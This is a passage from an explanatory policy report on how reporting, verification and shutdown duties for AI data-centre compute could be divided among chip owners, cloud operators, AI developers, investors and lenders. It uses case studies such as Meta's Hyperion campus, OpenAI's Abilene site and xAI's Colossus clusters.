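# Compute-Use Reporting and Safety Obligations for Owners of AI Data-Centre Capacity

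## AI data-centre capacity and the companies that own, run and rent it

Companies train and run advanced AI models in data centres, which are large buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips and the networking, power and cooling equipment the chips need. A site's capacity is the amount of computing it can do. Capacity now costs so much that the company using it has often not paid for all of it. An investment fund may own the building while a bank lends most of the money. A cloud company may install and run the chips, and a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic may rent them.

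Governments and researchers have proposed that some company in this chain should report what the machines do, check who the customers are, protect the site and be able to shut it down. Any such duty has to be assigned to a particular company, and the companies differ greatly in what they know and control.

### Units and conversions

In AI, "compute" means processing work done by chips. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. A total in FLOP measures the size of a piece of work, such as training a model, while a rate in FLOP per second measures the processing speed of a chip or a site. The two are easy to confuse because their abbreviations look almost the same.

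The H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that analysts still use as a yardstick, has a peak rate of just under 10^15 FLOP per second on numbers 16 bits long. No large cluster sustains its peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The share of the peak that they do achieve is the utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a big training run. For 100,000 such chips:

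- 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The example uses 10^26 FLOP because several legal thresholds do. The time needed depends on the assumptions. At 30% utilisation the run takes 39 days. With 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles about twice as fast, it could take two weeks. A tenth as many chips could also complete the run, in a little under ten months. A regulator who knows a site's computing rate can therefore work out how much computing the site could do in a given time, but only records of the run show how much a particular model took.

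US export controls use a third measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. For the H100 at 16 bits, that is roughly 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. At 8 bits the rate doubles and the bit length halves, so the score stays about the same, and a seller cannot lower it by quoting a different precision. TPP measures a single chip, not the number of chips in a building or how they have been used.

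Most AI data centres are used mainly for training, which produces a model or develops it further, and inference, which runs a finished model to produce outputs. A busy site may also be doing other work. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. The institute's earlier work suggested that most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments and a smaller part to final training runs. The large training runs that most rules target are therefore only a fraction of what a frontier developer's machines do.

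### Why regulators look at compute

The standard argument for using compute as a point of oversight comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. The paper begins by observing that developers have reliably obtained better models by using more compute. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. The other technical inputs, data and algorithms, are information that anyone can easily copy once it is published. Chips are physical objects, and from this the paper derives four properties that make compute governable.

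First, large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of an eight-chip H100 system at 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, the 100,000 chips in the example above would need about 128 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A site of that size needs permits, a grid connection and a building visible in satellite images. The paper described AI supercomputers that consumed up to dozens of megawatts. The largest sites have since passed several hundred, which makes them even easier to find.

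Finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it, however, which is why there are calls for reporting duties. According to the paper, a data centre might also be hidden underground or inside another industrial facility. Identifying the models on a site would require its owner to monitor and report how the computers are used, which would raise privacy problems.

Compute is also excludable, unlike a published algorithm. Anyone who wants to use AI chips must possess them or rent them from someone who does, and whoever possesses them can generally keep others out, as a last resort by unplugging the network or power cable. A chip has finite throughput, so one user's work displaces another's, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm at once.

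The third property is that people can count compute. Chips come in whole numbers with known specifications, whereas the talent of a research team is much harder to measure. The fourth is concentration. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The paper put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the commonest type of AI chip) at over 90%, and a few large firms dominated cloud services. A regulator therefore has few companies to deal with. Design has become somewhat less concentrated since: about three quarters of Google's compute now comes from chips it designs itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

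Sastry and colleagues expect regulation of the harmful use of finished models, the approach most product law takes, but doubt that it would suffice against the worst risks. A single copy of a model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips, so deployments are hard to find. Thieves can steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model beyond regulators' reach. Some harms, such as those from a pathogen design, would also spread far beyond the place of use. Training needs far more hardware in one place than running a copy does, and it happens before the copies exist.

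The objections are serious, and the paper lists many of them. Better algorithms and chips let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so any fixed compute threshold becomes less meaningful over time. Some narrow models, such as those for military use, could be dangerous at small scale. Training spread over many data centres would be harder to detect. Monitoring can leak trade secrets, and control over compute can concentrate power in whoever exercises it. In response, the paper proposes leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone and reserving strong controls for risks that justify acting in advance. It also acknowledges that policymakers have little experience with such measures, so its case rests on the nature of the hardware rather than a record of working schemes.

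The power to exclude others belongs to whoever possesses the chips. Possession is a matter of fact, and the possessor may not hold legal title. This distinction hardly mattered when one cloud company owned the building and the machines and ran them, but it often matters in the financing arrangements of 2025 and 2026.

### Who holds the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is a public estimate of how the world's AI chips are divided among companies. Epoch AI converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed in 8-bit calculations with that of the H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million. The world total passed 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's January 2026 data, with a power demand of over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

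Most AI data-centre capacity belongs to hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google accounts for about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022. This growing concentration helps a regulator that wants to start with only a few companies.

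The companies that use this capacity are a different set from those that own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. By Epoch AI's median estimates, at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and xAI, Elon Musk's laboratory, 0.62 million. The ranges are wide. DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because Google does not disclose how it divides its machines between its laboratory, its products and its cloud customers. On the assumptions of the worked example, OpenAI's capacity would deliver 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours if the company could use all of it for one run, which would be difficult because the chips are scattered over many sites.

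The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, or two fifths of 15 million. Epoch AI likewise concluded in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories. Much of the rest is used to rank advertisements, recommend videos or serve other cloud customers. A duty on every owner of AI chips would therefore cover a lot of capacity unrelated to frontier models. If the duty applied only to frontier developers, most capacity would fall outside it.

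These figures have weaknesses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the Nvidia part starts from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. Its Chinese totals leave out smuggled chips. More important here, Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, without strict legal criteria. It credits a technology company with compute that outside investors may partly own through a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created to hold one asset and its debt. It gives some of xAI's data centres and Meta's Hyperion campus as examples. The estimate is therefore a better guide to who controls the compute than to who legally owns it.

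### The parties to a data centre

A "capacity owner" is any entity with legal title to the building, the chips or both. An "operator" controls the machines from day to day and can grant, log or cut access to them. An operator that supplies compute to customers, or to its own AI laboratory, is a "compute provider". A "tenant" is a company that leases space, power or machines. Compute providers usually sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents access to machines and runs its own software on them.

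*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines compute providers to include large companies that use their machines only for themselves. Otherwise, a technology company could escape a rule on providers by calling its use internal or by declining to call itself a customer. The paper proposes that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers, based on what they can already observe.

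| Role | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Investor or SPV: holds the equity, or title to one campus or stock of chips | Rent, budgets and whatever reports the contract grants | A sale, an extension or new spending; nothing from hour to hour |
| Lender: finances the asset against security | Payments, accounts and progress of construction | Further loans; after a default, it can enforce its security |
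| Landlord: provides the building, power and cooling | Power draw, cooling load, deliveries and visitors | Power or entry for a hall or a site, within the terms of the lease |
| Chip owner: has title to the machines | Number, type and agreed location of the chips | Sale or re-lease when the contract ends; current use only if it is also the operator |
| Operator: runs the machines | Customer accounts, bills, hours of use and basic technical data on the hardware | One customer's access or one job, quickly |
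| Cloud reseller: rents capacity and sells it on | Its own customers and their bills; machine data if it also runs the software layer | Its own customers' accounts |
| AI developer: trains and runs the models | Code, data, the model and the purpose of a run | Its own runs, one at a time |

The operator's row follows Heim and colleagues, who judge that billing and basic technical data would probably let a provider distinguish large-scale training from inference and add up the compute used. To find out which training data a customer used or whether it ran a given safety test, the provider would also need the customer's code and data. The rows for investors, lenders and landlords are inferences from what leases and loans normally contain, and a particular contract may give a party more than the table shows. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, contracts have become a main way to divide responsibilities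 between operators, hyperscalers and tenants, so the parties can agree to terms that differ from any entry in the table.

A landlord can intervene only in blunt ways, such as cutting the power to a whole hall. That would stop a suspect training run, but also a hospital's image analysis if both were running there. The AI developer can make the finest distinctions between workloads, but its conduct is what the rules are meant to check. That leaves the operator with an unusual combination of knowledge and control, though "operator" can refer to different companies at the same site.

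Resellers also make it harder for compute suppliers to identify who runs a workload. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its compute from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and rents it to its own customers. The neocloud deals with Microsoft, and only Microsoft holds the customer account of the company that runs the workload.

### How title, control and use divide in practice

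Google comes closest to owning, running and using its AI data-centre capacity itself. It owns a very large fleet of chips, and its laboratory, DeepMind, uses part of it, so one corporate group can answer for the machines, the access logs and the model. But the group also rents capacity to outsiders, including Anthropic, which makes Google both DeepMind's parent and a compute provider to one of DeepMind's competitors.

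Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture that will not run it. Meta confirmed in October 2025 that it had formed the venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, to develop and own the site. According to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025), the funds hold 80% and Meta 20%, and the partners committed about $27 billion for buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. That list does not include chips, so the venture appears to own the buildings and supporting equipment, while Meta provides the computing hardware at its own expense. Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds issued by the venture, which is named Beignet.

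Meta will operate the Hyperion campus and lease all of it. Meta says the initial lease runs for four years, with options to extend, and that it has guaranteed a capped payment linked to the campus's value if it leaves during the first 16 years of operation and certain conditions are met. Four years is short for a hyperscale lease, which Bisnow notes typically runs for at least ten. Meta says it wanted flexibility. The investment blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, interprets the short lease periods as a way to keep rating agencies from treating the lease as debt, and also describes a second company, Laidley, which is under Beignet and will own the campus itself. The blog is a weak source for both points. But if it is right about Laidley, a regulator who wrote to "the owner" of Hyperion would reach a company two steps removed from the investors, with no evident part in running the machines.

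At Abilene, Texas, the flagship site of OpenAI's Stargate project, the chain of companies is longer. CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project* identifies the developer as a joint venture of Blue Owl, the data-centre company Crusoe and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure. The venture plans eight buildings with 1.2 gigawatts of capacity, at a cost of about $15 billion. TechSpot reported that JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion of that and that Oracle would spend roughly $40 billion on Nvidia chips for the site. The chips would therefore cost well over twice as much as the buildings and belong to a different company.

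Oracle leases the campus for 15 years, as The Decoder reported in 2025, and OpenAI uses it. Hemmadi (2025), in *Crusoe lands US$11.6B in financing for OpenAI’s biggest data centre*, described OpenAI as buying processing power from Oracle, while the technology writer Siegler called the arrangement a sub-lease. The difference matters for oversight because a company that sells processing power normally keeps control of the machines and records their use, whereas one that sub-leases a site may hand over both the control and the record-keeping. If OpenAI is buying processing power, which is the more common description, Oracle is the operator. But The Decoder reported that Crusoe will "operate" the facility, presumably meaning the building, power and cooling. If a statute placed a duty on "the operator of a data centre" without defining "operator", each company could claim that the duty fell on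 the other.

Siegler also noted that Stargate, the company whose name the project uses, had not itself invested in the site at that point, so the project's public name did not show who owned the land, buildings or chips at Abilene in 2025.

**Colossus.** Before SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, xAI was, in Epoch AI's judgement, the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used. But other companies own a good part of the equipment at its Colossus data centres, in and around Memphis, Tennessee. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the registration statement for its June 2026 share listing, an xAI subsidiary leases computing and related equipment from Valor Equity Partners under three agreements. Payments over the life of the leases total about $20.2 billion ($6,986 million, $6,633 million and $6,587 million), and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them. Valor's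 founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

A news report reposted on Longport gives terms for one such vehicle, though they are less certain than the figures in the filing. The vehicle pays for the chips but not for any of the energy infrastructure. xAI may buy the chips when the lease ends, and if it no longer needs them, the vehicle can lease or sell them elsewhere. The vehicle has no part in running the chips day to day, but it could decide where tens of thousands of them go. A rule that tracked only buildings and operators would not follow the chips when the vehicle moved them to a new user.

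In 2026 SpaceX also began renting data-centre capacity to its rivals. In May it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs, while its own laboratory stayed at Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Fortune (2026) later reported that Anthropic was renting about 325,000 GPUs across the Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month. The increase probably reflects capacity that Anthropic added at Colossus 2. The machines were mainly for inference, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

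Google, which has the largest fleet in the world, followed in June with a contract to rent about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month. It pays more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic does, perhaps for newer models, so a GPU count alone is a poor measure of capacity. According to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, in the newsletter measuredai, the contract runs from October 2026 to June 2029 and is meant to provide more capacity for Google's Gemini models. These rentals accounted for almost all of the $2.6 billion that SpaceX's AI division earned in its first quarter as a listed company, as reported in The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

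A compute provider in this position can observe how heavily a competitor uses its machines, and it has some power to take them away. In public posts collected by the software developer Willison, Musk wrote that SpaceX would supply compute to AI companies that take the right steps to ensure their AI is good for humanity, and that it reserved the right to reclaim the compute depending on how a customer's AI behaves. It is unclear whether the contracts contain such a right beyond the 90 days' notice. If they do, a private company can already shut down a frontier developer's service under a standard that no public body has set.

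Colossus 2 had one more outside user in the spring of 2026, the coding company Cursor, which did part of the training for its Composer model there. According to measuredai, the agreement exchanged compute for data and intellectual property, with no cash rent. A reporting rule that relied on invoices to find customers could therefore have missed this training run on one of the largest clusters in the world. SpaceX has since bought Cursor.

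## Which party should bear which duty

Most proposals for overseeing AI data centres start with the compute provider, because it runs the machines and holds the customers' accounts. Heim and colleagues set out the argument at length in 2024. It rests on four premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes more capacity than all but a few companies can supply.
2. A provider can tell what kind of work a customer is running, and how much compute it takes, without reading the customer's code or data.
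3. A provider can cut a customer off.
4. Governments cannot rely on developers' own reports alone.

They conclude that providers should keep records on their largest customers, report some of that information to the government and check what the customers claim. These duties would supplement the developer's own.

### What the four roles require

As a securer, a provider protects the building, hardware and network, which requires guards, locks, up-to-date firmware, firewalls and reliable separation between different customers' work. The customer must protect its own accounts, staff and software. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state's hacking group. A security duty would therefore have to require more than current commercial practice, at least from providers whose machines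 can train frontier models.

A record keeper stores information about who its customers are, which hardware they used and for how long. Providers already collect most of this to bill customers and maintain their machines. Six of them, large and small, told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often also track how heavily the chips are used and how the chips communicate. A provider could hold most records itself and release them only under a warrant, but automatically report any very large training run.

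Verification means actively checking a customer's claims. Suppose a developer declares that it is training several small models, which would fall below a legal threshold, and not one large model. The provider compares the declaration with the actual pattern of use and flags a mismatch. It can probably also confirm who the customer is and estimate the compute used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the calculation for each customer:

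compute = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

The result covers everything the customer ran, so it is an upper limit on any single training run.

An enforcer restricts access, for example by withholding a large cluster until the developer proves that it has notified the government, slowing a suspicious job during an investigation, or closing the account. Providers can close an account easily and do so routinely, but to block one model without disrupting the customer's other work, they would currently have to look inside the workload. The enforcer role that Heim and colleagues propose would also need new law, since no US authority in 2024 explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer may lose access, and a way to appeal.

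*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a stricter version. Providers would log all access under the user's verified identity, collect documents about intended AI projects and refuse compute above a threshold to anyone unverified. Heim and colleagues would confine most duties to the few customers that use enough compute for frontier AI. That limit keeps costs down and spares ordinary customers, but it makes the scheme depend heavily on choosing the right threshold.

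### The theory of gatekeepers and intermediaries

Lawyers have long debated when to penalise someone for failing to prevent another person's wrongdoing. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve a client's false accounts. Banks work under similar rules. In 2024, the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion for failures in its customer checks, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites the case as a model for enforcement against cloud companies.

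Gatekeeper liability supplements direct penalties on the wrongdoer, and it is hard to justify. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that it makes sense only if combining the two deters misconduct at a lower cost than other arrangements. By this test, the case for it looks weak for the leading AI developers, which are few, rich and easy to find, so a government can fine them directly. Gatekeeper duties add more where direct penalties do not work because a customer hides behind a shell company, is beyond the reach of the courts, or has a model that could do more damage than any fine could repair. Providers can also act before the harm occurs, and since they already hold much of the data, a narrow duty would be relatively cheap.

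Political scientists study the same arrangement from the regulator's side. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as involving three parties: a regulator, a target and an intermediary between them. Regulators use intermediaries for their access to the target, expertise, independence or standing with the public. Airlines, for example, act as intermediaries when they check passengers' identities. Compute providers clearly have the access and the expertise.

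Their independence is more doubtful. A monitor is credible only if it is independent of the company it monitors, and it loses some of that independence if it relies on the company for money. Abbott and his co-authors give the example of credit-rating agencies. Regulators used the agencies' ratings in setting banks' capital requirements before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies earned enormous profits, and critics widely blamed them for favouring private interests and failing at the task. *Enriching the RIT framework*, by the same authors, adds that intermediaries have their own goals, so the choice of intermediary matters as much as the rule it applies.

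Intermediaries can also acquire too much power. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers*, a study of laws that make companies police their business partners, finds the method promising for regulators with few resources. But Van Loo warns that a badly designed scheme would give the enforcing company broad, unaccountable authority. Musk's claim that SpaceX may reclaim compute depending on how a customer's AI behaves suggests how a company could use such authority in this industry.

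### Whether large training runs still pass through a few suppliers

The first premise remains strong for the largest developers. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with only six infrastructure partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), a Reuters report on the company's draft prospectus. A regulator with access to those six companies' records could track much of Anthropic's capacity.

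Concentration is weaker when models are used than when they are trained. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make control through compute partly obsolete. People can run these models on machines that large cloud companies don't own, although the original training still needs a big cluster. *Beyond Training* also points out that the providers that allocate training clusters serve inference requests too, so customer checks and record keeping could apply to both. Extending these duties to inference would cover models running on large clouds but miss copies running elsewhere.

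A developer could also divide its work among several suppliers. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company rents 20,000 H100s from each of five providers for 30 days. With the same chip speed and utilisation as in the earlier example:

- each provider records 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP
- the five together supply about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

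A customer can split its compute use among several providers so that each sees only one fifth of the threshold, although the total exceeds it. Banks call the equivalent practice structuring, where someone splits a large payment into several small ones to avoid a report. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* concludes that audits of compute would probably need a platform on which cloud companies share information. Such a platform would put competitors' customer data in one place, and Heim and colleagues warn of problems with trade secrets and antitrust law. They also want providers to record the rate of use along with the total, because a customer could train part of a model with one provider and finish it with another.

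Heim and colleagues think the economics limit structuring. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold were just above existing models, a developer would have to find more than ten large suppliers, and coordinating training across them would be slow and costly. This argument works for a run far above the threshold, but a developer that can accept the loss of efficiency could split a run only slightly above it between two suppliers.

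Developers can also avoid the rules by renting machines in a country with weaker ones, without relocating their staff, because customers use data centres remotely. Heim and colleagues accept that a country acting alone could drive away business and lose track of the riskiest projects. They suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar oversight, though this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in chip-making.

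Long contracts make the largest laboratories unlikely to change supplier suddenly. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). But these suppliers have data centres in many countries, so a laboratory's work could still move to a site under another government without a change of supplier.

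### What providers can see, and what only developers know

Rules for large training runs use the size of a run to indicate how dangerous the resulting model might be. Size has become a less reliable indicator, partly because algorithms have improved and partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so needs much less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, fine-tuning and training spread across several sites as ways around existing thresholds, and finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of detecting them.

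A provider that classifies work as training or inference by its outward pattern may misjudge reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and adjusts its weights accordingly. Generating the attempts is inference, even though its purpose is training. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run by letting it compute for longer on each question.

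These changes do not affect a provider's total for each customer, which counts every chip-hour whatever its purpose, but the total does not show what the compute was for. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated that at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 was for serving customers. The filing describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how the company divides it between research, training and customers. A cloud company would struggle to work out that division from its bills, and it sees only the machines it supplies.

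The best reason for placing some duties on developers is that they know the purpose of a run, the training data and the results of safety tests. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a scheme based on this knowledge in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). Companies would regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and outside customers, and third-party auditors would check the reports. Lifland's larger aim is to let developers prove that they are slowing AI development, but the disclosures could also support other rules.

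*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such a report might work. The developer logs each workload's chip-hours, owner and chip type and, where relevant, its model and data. It sorts the workloads by whether they advance the company's AI capabilities and publishes each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. An auditor checks the result. Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak against a company determined to cheat. They estimate that further measures could reduce the error to about 6%, but nobody has tried the system at a frontier laboratory under real pressure.

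Two of the dangers they name are deception by executives and the use of compute outside the company's own accounts. Lifland's auditors face the same problem, because they have to confirm both that the logged machines do what the company claims and that no other machines exist. A provider's records would help a great deal. If a developer's suppliers billed it for 100 million chip-hours and its log contains 92 million, an auditor who compares the two records knows that 8 million need an explanation.

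Confidentiality limits how much of this information should circulate. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme needs only technical data about a few large companies, and that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. This answers only part of the concern, because data on how efficiently a laboratory uses its chips could still be valuable to a provider that has its own laboratory. Anthropic already warns in its prospectus, Hindustan Times reports, that cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

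One remedy is for providers to report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Another is confidential computing, in which hardware shields the customer's code and data but can confirm selected facts about them. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that confidential computing had not yet been fully tested in commercial use. It would be simpler to let the provider's compliance staff send records to a regulator or auditor and bar the company's AI and sales teams from seeing them.

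### Whether developers' own reports are enough

Developers have a poor record of disclosure where the law already requires it. The EU's AI Act obliges companies that make general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not done so, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Small open-source teams had published adequate summaries, so the task was possible.

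The case supports the fourth premise, but it does not show that providers are the remedy. Anyone could see that the companies had failed to publish, and a cloud company could not have supplied the missing information because it does not normally know what data its customers use. Provider records are useful when a developer does file a report but understates its compute or omits a run.

There is little evidence that provider reporting works in practice. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told companies to declare clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast networking, and told cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained very large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the order as proof that such reporting is workable, but concedes that nobody has tested its accuracy against customers who try to deceive. Even calling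 the reporting workable seems generous, because the rule for cloud companies was still a proposal when Heim and colleagues wrote in March 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Providers that own, compete with or depend on their customers

A provider can cut off access, but it might not be willing to do so to a major customer. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds an economic stake of roughly 9%. Anthropic's prospectus describes the large cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Sales of Claude through customers' cloud accounts made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

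The cloud companies also depend on the laboratories. Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?* (2026) cites estimates by the investment bank Jefferies that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about 45% of revenue at Google Cloud Platform, 25% at Microsoft's Azure and 6% at Amazon Web Services in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon's future sales depend more heavily on the two laboratories than its current sales do. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* (2026) relays a May report by The Information that the two made up about half of the $2 trillion in contracted future revenue at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. A provider that suspended either customer would lose revenue, and its share price might fall.

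This is close to the position of the rating agencies, except that the provider may also be its customer's rival. A provider could overlook violations by a laboratory in which it has invested, or apply the rules harshly to one that competes with its own laboratory. Heim and colleagues warned of the first danger in 2024, writing that close partnerships create unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend outside inspection, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. Governments could license providers and make the licence conditional on compliance.

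A duty to report can also change the provider's incentives. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers how an international inspector might decide whether a cloud provider or its customer was to blame for a violation. The inspector would suspect the customer if the provider reported the violation, and would suspect both if the provider should have noticed it but stayed silent. A provider that stays silent to protect a valuable customer therefore takes a risk, but only if inspections or whistleblowers have a fair chance of exposing the violation.

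When a developer runs its own cluster, no other company can report on it. Heim and colleagues define "compute provider" broadly enough that the reporting duty falls on the developer itself. Because this leaves no independent check, they suggest that the regulator inspect directly in these cases.

### What companies and other groups have asked for

In May 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that governments license the most capable AI models and the data centres that run them, and require cloud companies to know their customers. Most governments have not considered regulating data centres this much. The plan would have given Microsoft new duties, but it might also have suited the company, which could easily afford them. Heim and colleagues warn that compliance costs can keep smaller providers out of the market and increase the power of the largest.

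In 2023, the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the US president, criticised the idea of making American cloud companies verify every foreign customer. According to Heim and colleagues, the committee argued that the measure would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. A duty limited to frontier-scale customers would avoid much of this because it would affect only a handful of companies.

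Developers' recent proposals about data centres have concentrated on matters other than compute-use reporting. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that in November 2026 OpenAI promised to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need, reduce their power use when demand is high and stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials. It also asked lawmakers to make some of these commitments compulsory. None of the measures Deutscher describes concerns reporting what the machines compute. They respond to the communities around the sites, and OpenAI announced them two days after an election in which voters approved dozens of local limits on AI infrastructure.

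Advocacy groups concerned with AI risk have moved towards supporting disclosure by developers. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Compute providers could not supply that information from their own records.

The European Court of Justice struck down two agreements on transferring Europeans' data to the United States because they did not protect privacy adequately, and by 2024 privacy groups were planning to contest a third. Heim and colleagues expect similar challenges if American cloud companies have to report on customers in Europe. They suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would then share some information with the US government.

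### Matching duties to parties

The evidence favours dividing the duties by what each party knows and controls. Providers can count chip-hours and cut access, while developers can explain what the compute was for. Neither should be the final judge of its own compliance. When a laboratory rents from a cloud company, an auditor can compare the two parties' records, and the comparison is more reliable if the cloud company has no stake in the laboratory. A laboratory with its own cluster controls both sets of records, so the auditor needs direct access to the machines and outside evidence, such as a register of chip sales, which Heim and colleagues propose as a check on providers.

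| Duty | Party best placed | Laboratory using its own cluster | Laboratory renting from a cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a large cluster and its location | Operator | Laboratory declares it; regulator compares the declaration with chip sales | Cloud company declares it |
| Secure the building, hardware and network | Operator | Laboratory | Cloud company; laboratory protects its own accounts, code and staff access |
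| Check who the customer is | Company that holds the customer's account | Applies only if the laboratory rents capacity to others | Cloud company; a reseller checks its own customers |
| Record total compute used | Operator | Laboratory, from machine logs open to inspection | Each cloud company for its share; regulator or auditor adds up the shares |
| Report what the compute was for | Developer | Laboratory | Laboratory |
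| Report safety tests and known risks | Developer | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| Verify the reports | Independent auditor or regulator | Auditor inspects machines and logs and can interview staff | Auditor compares the laboratory's log with the cloud companies' records |
| Stop a dangerous run | Developer first, operator as a backstop | Laboratory, if necessary on the regulator's order; no separate operator can step in | Laboratory; if it refuses, cloud company on the regulator's order |

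## Investors, lenders and landlords who do not run the machines

Dividing duties between operators and developers leaves out the funds, banks and landlords that pay for many of the buildings and chips but may never run the machines. Whether they should have any duties depends on which powers of ownership they hold.

### Title, possession, control and knowledge

Title is legal ownership, which normally includes the right to sell or lease an asset. Possession is physical custody. Control of a data centre is the power to decide who may use its machines and what runs on them. Knowledge covers what a company knows about that use and, in some areas of law, what it should have known.

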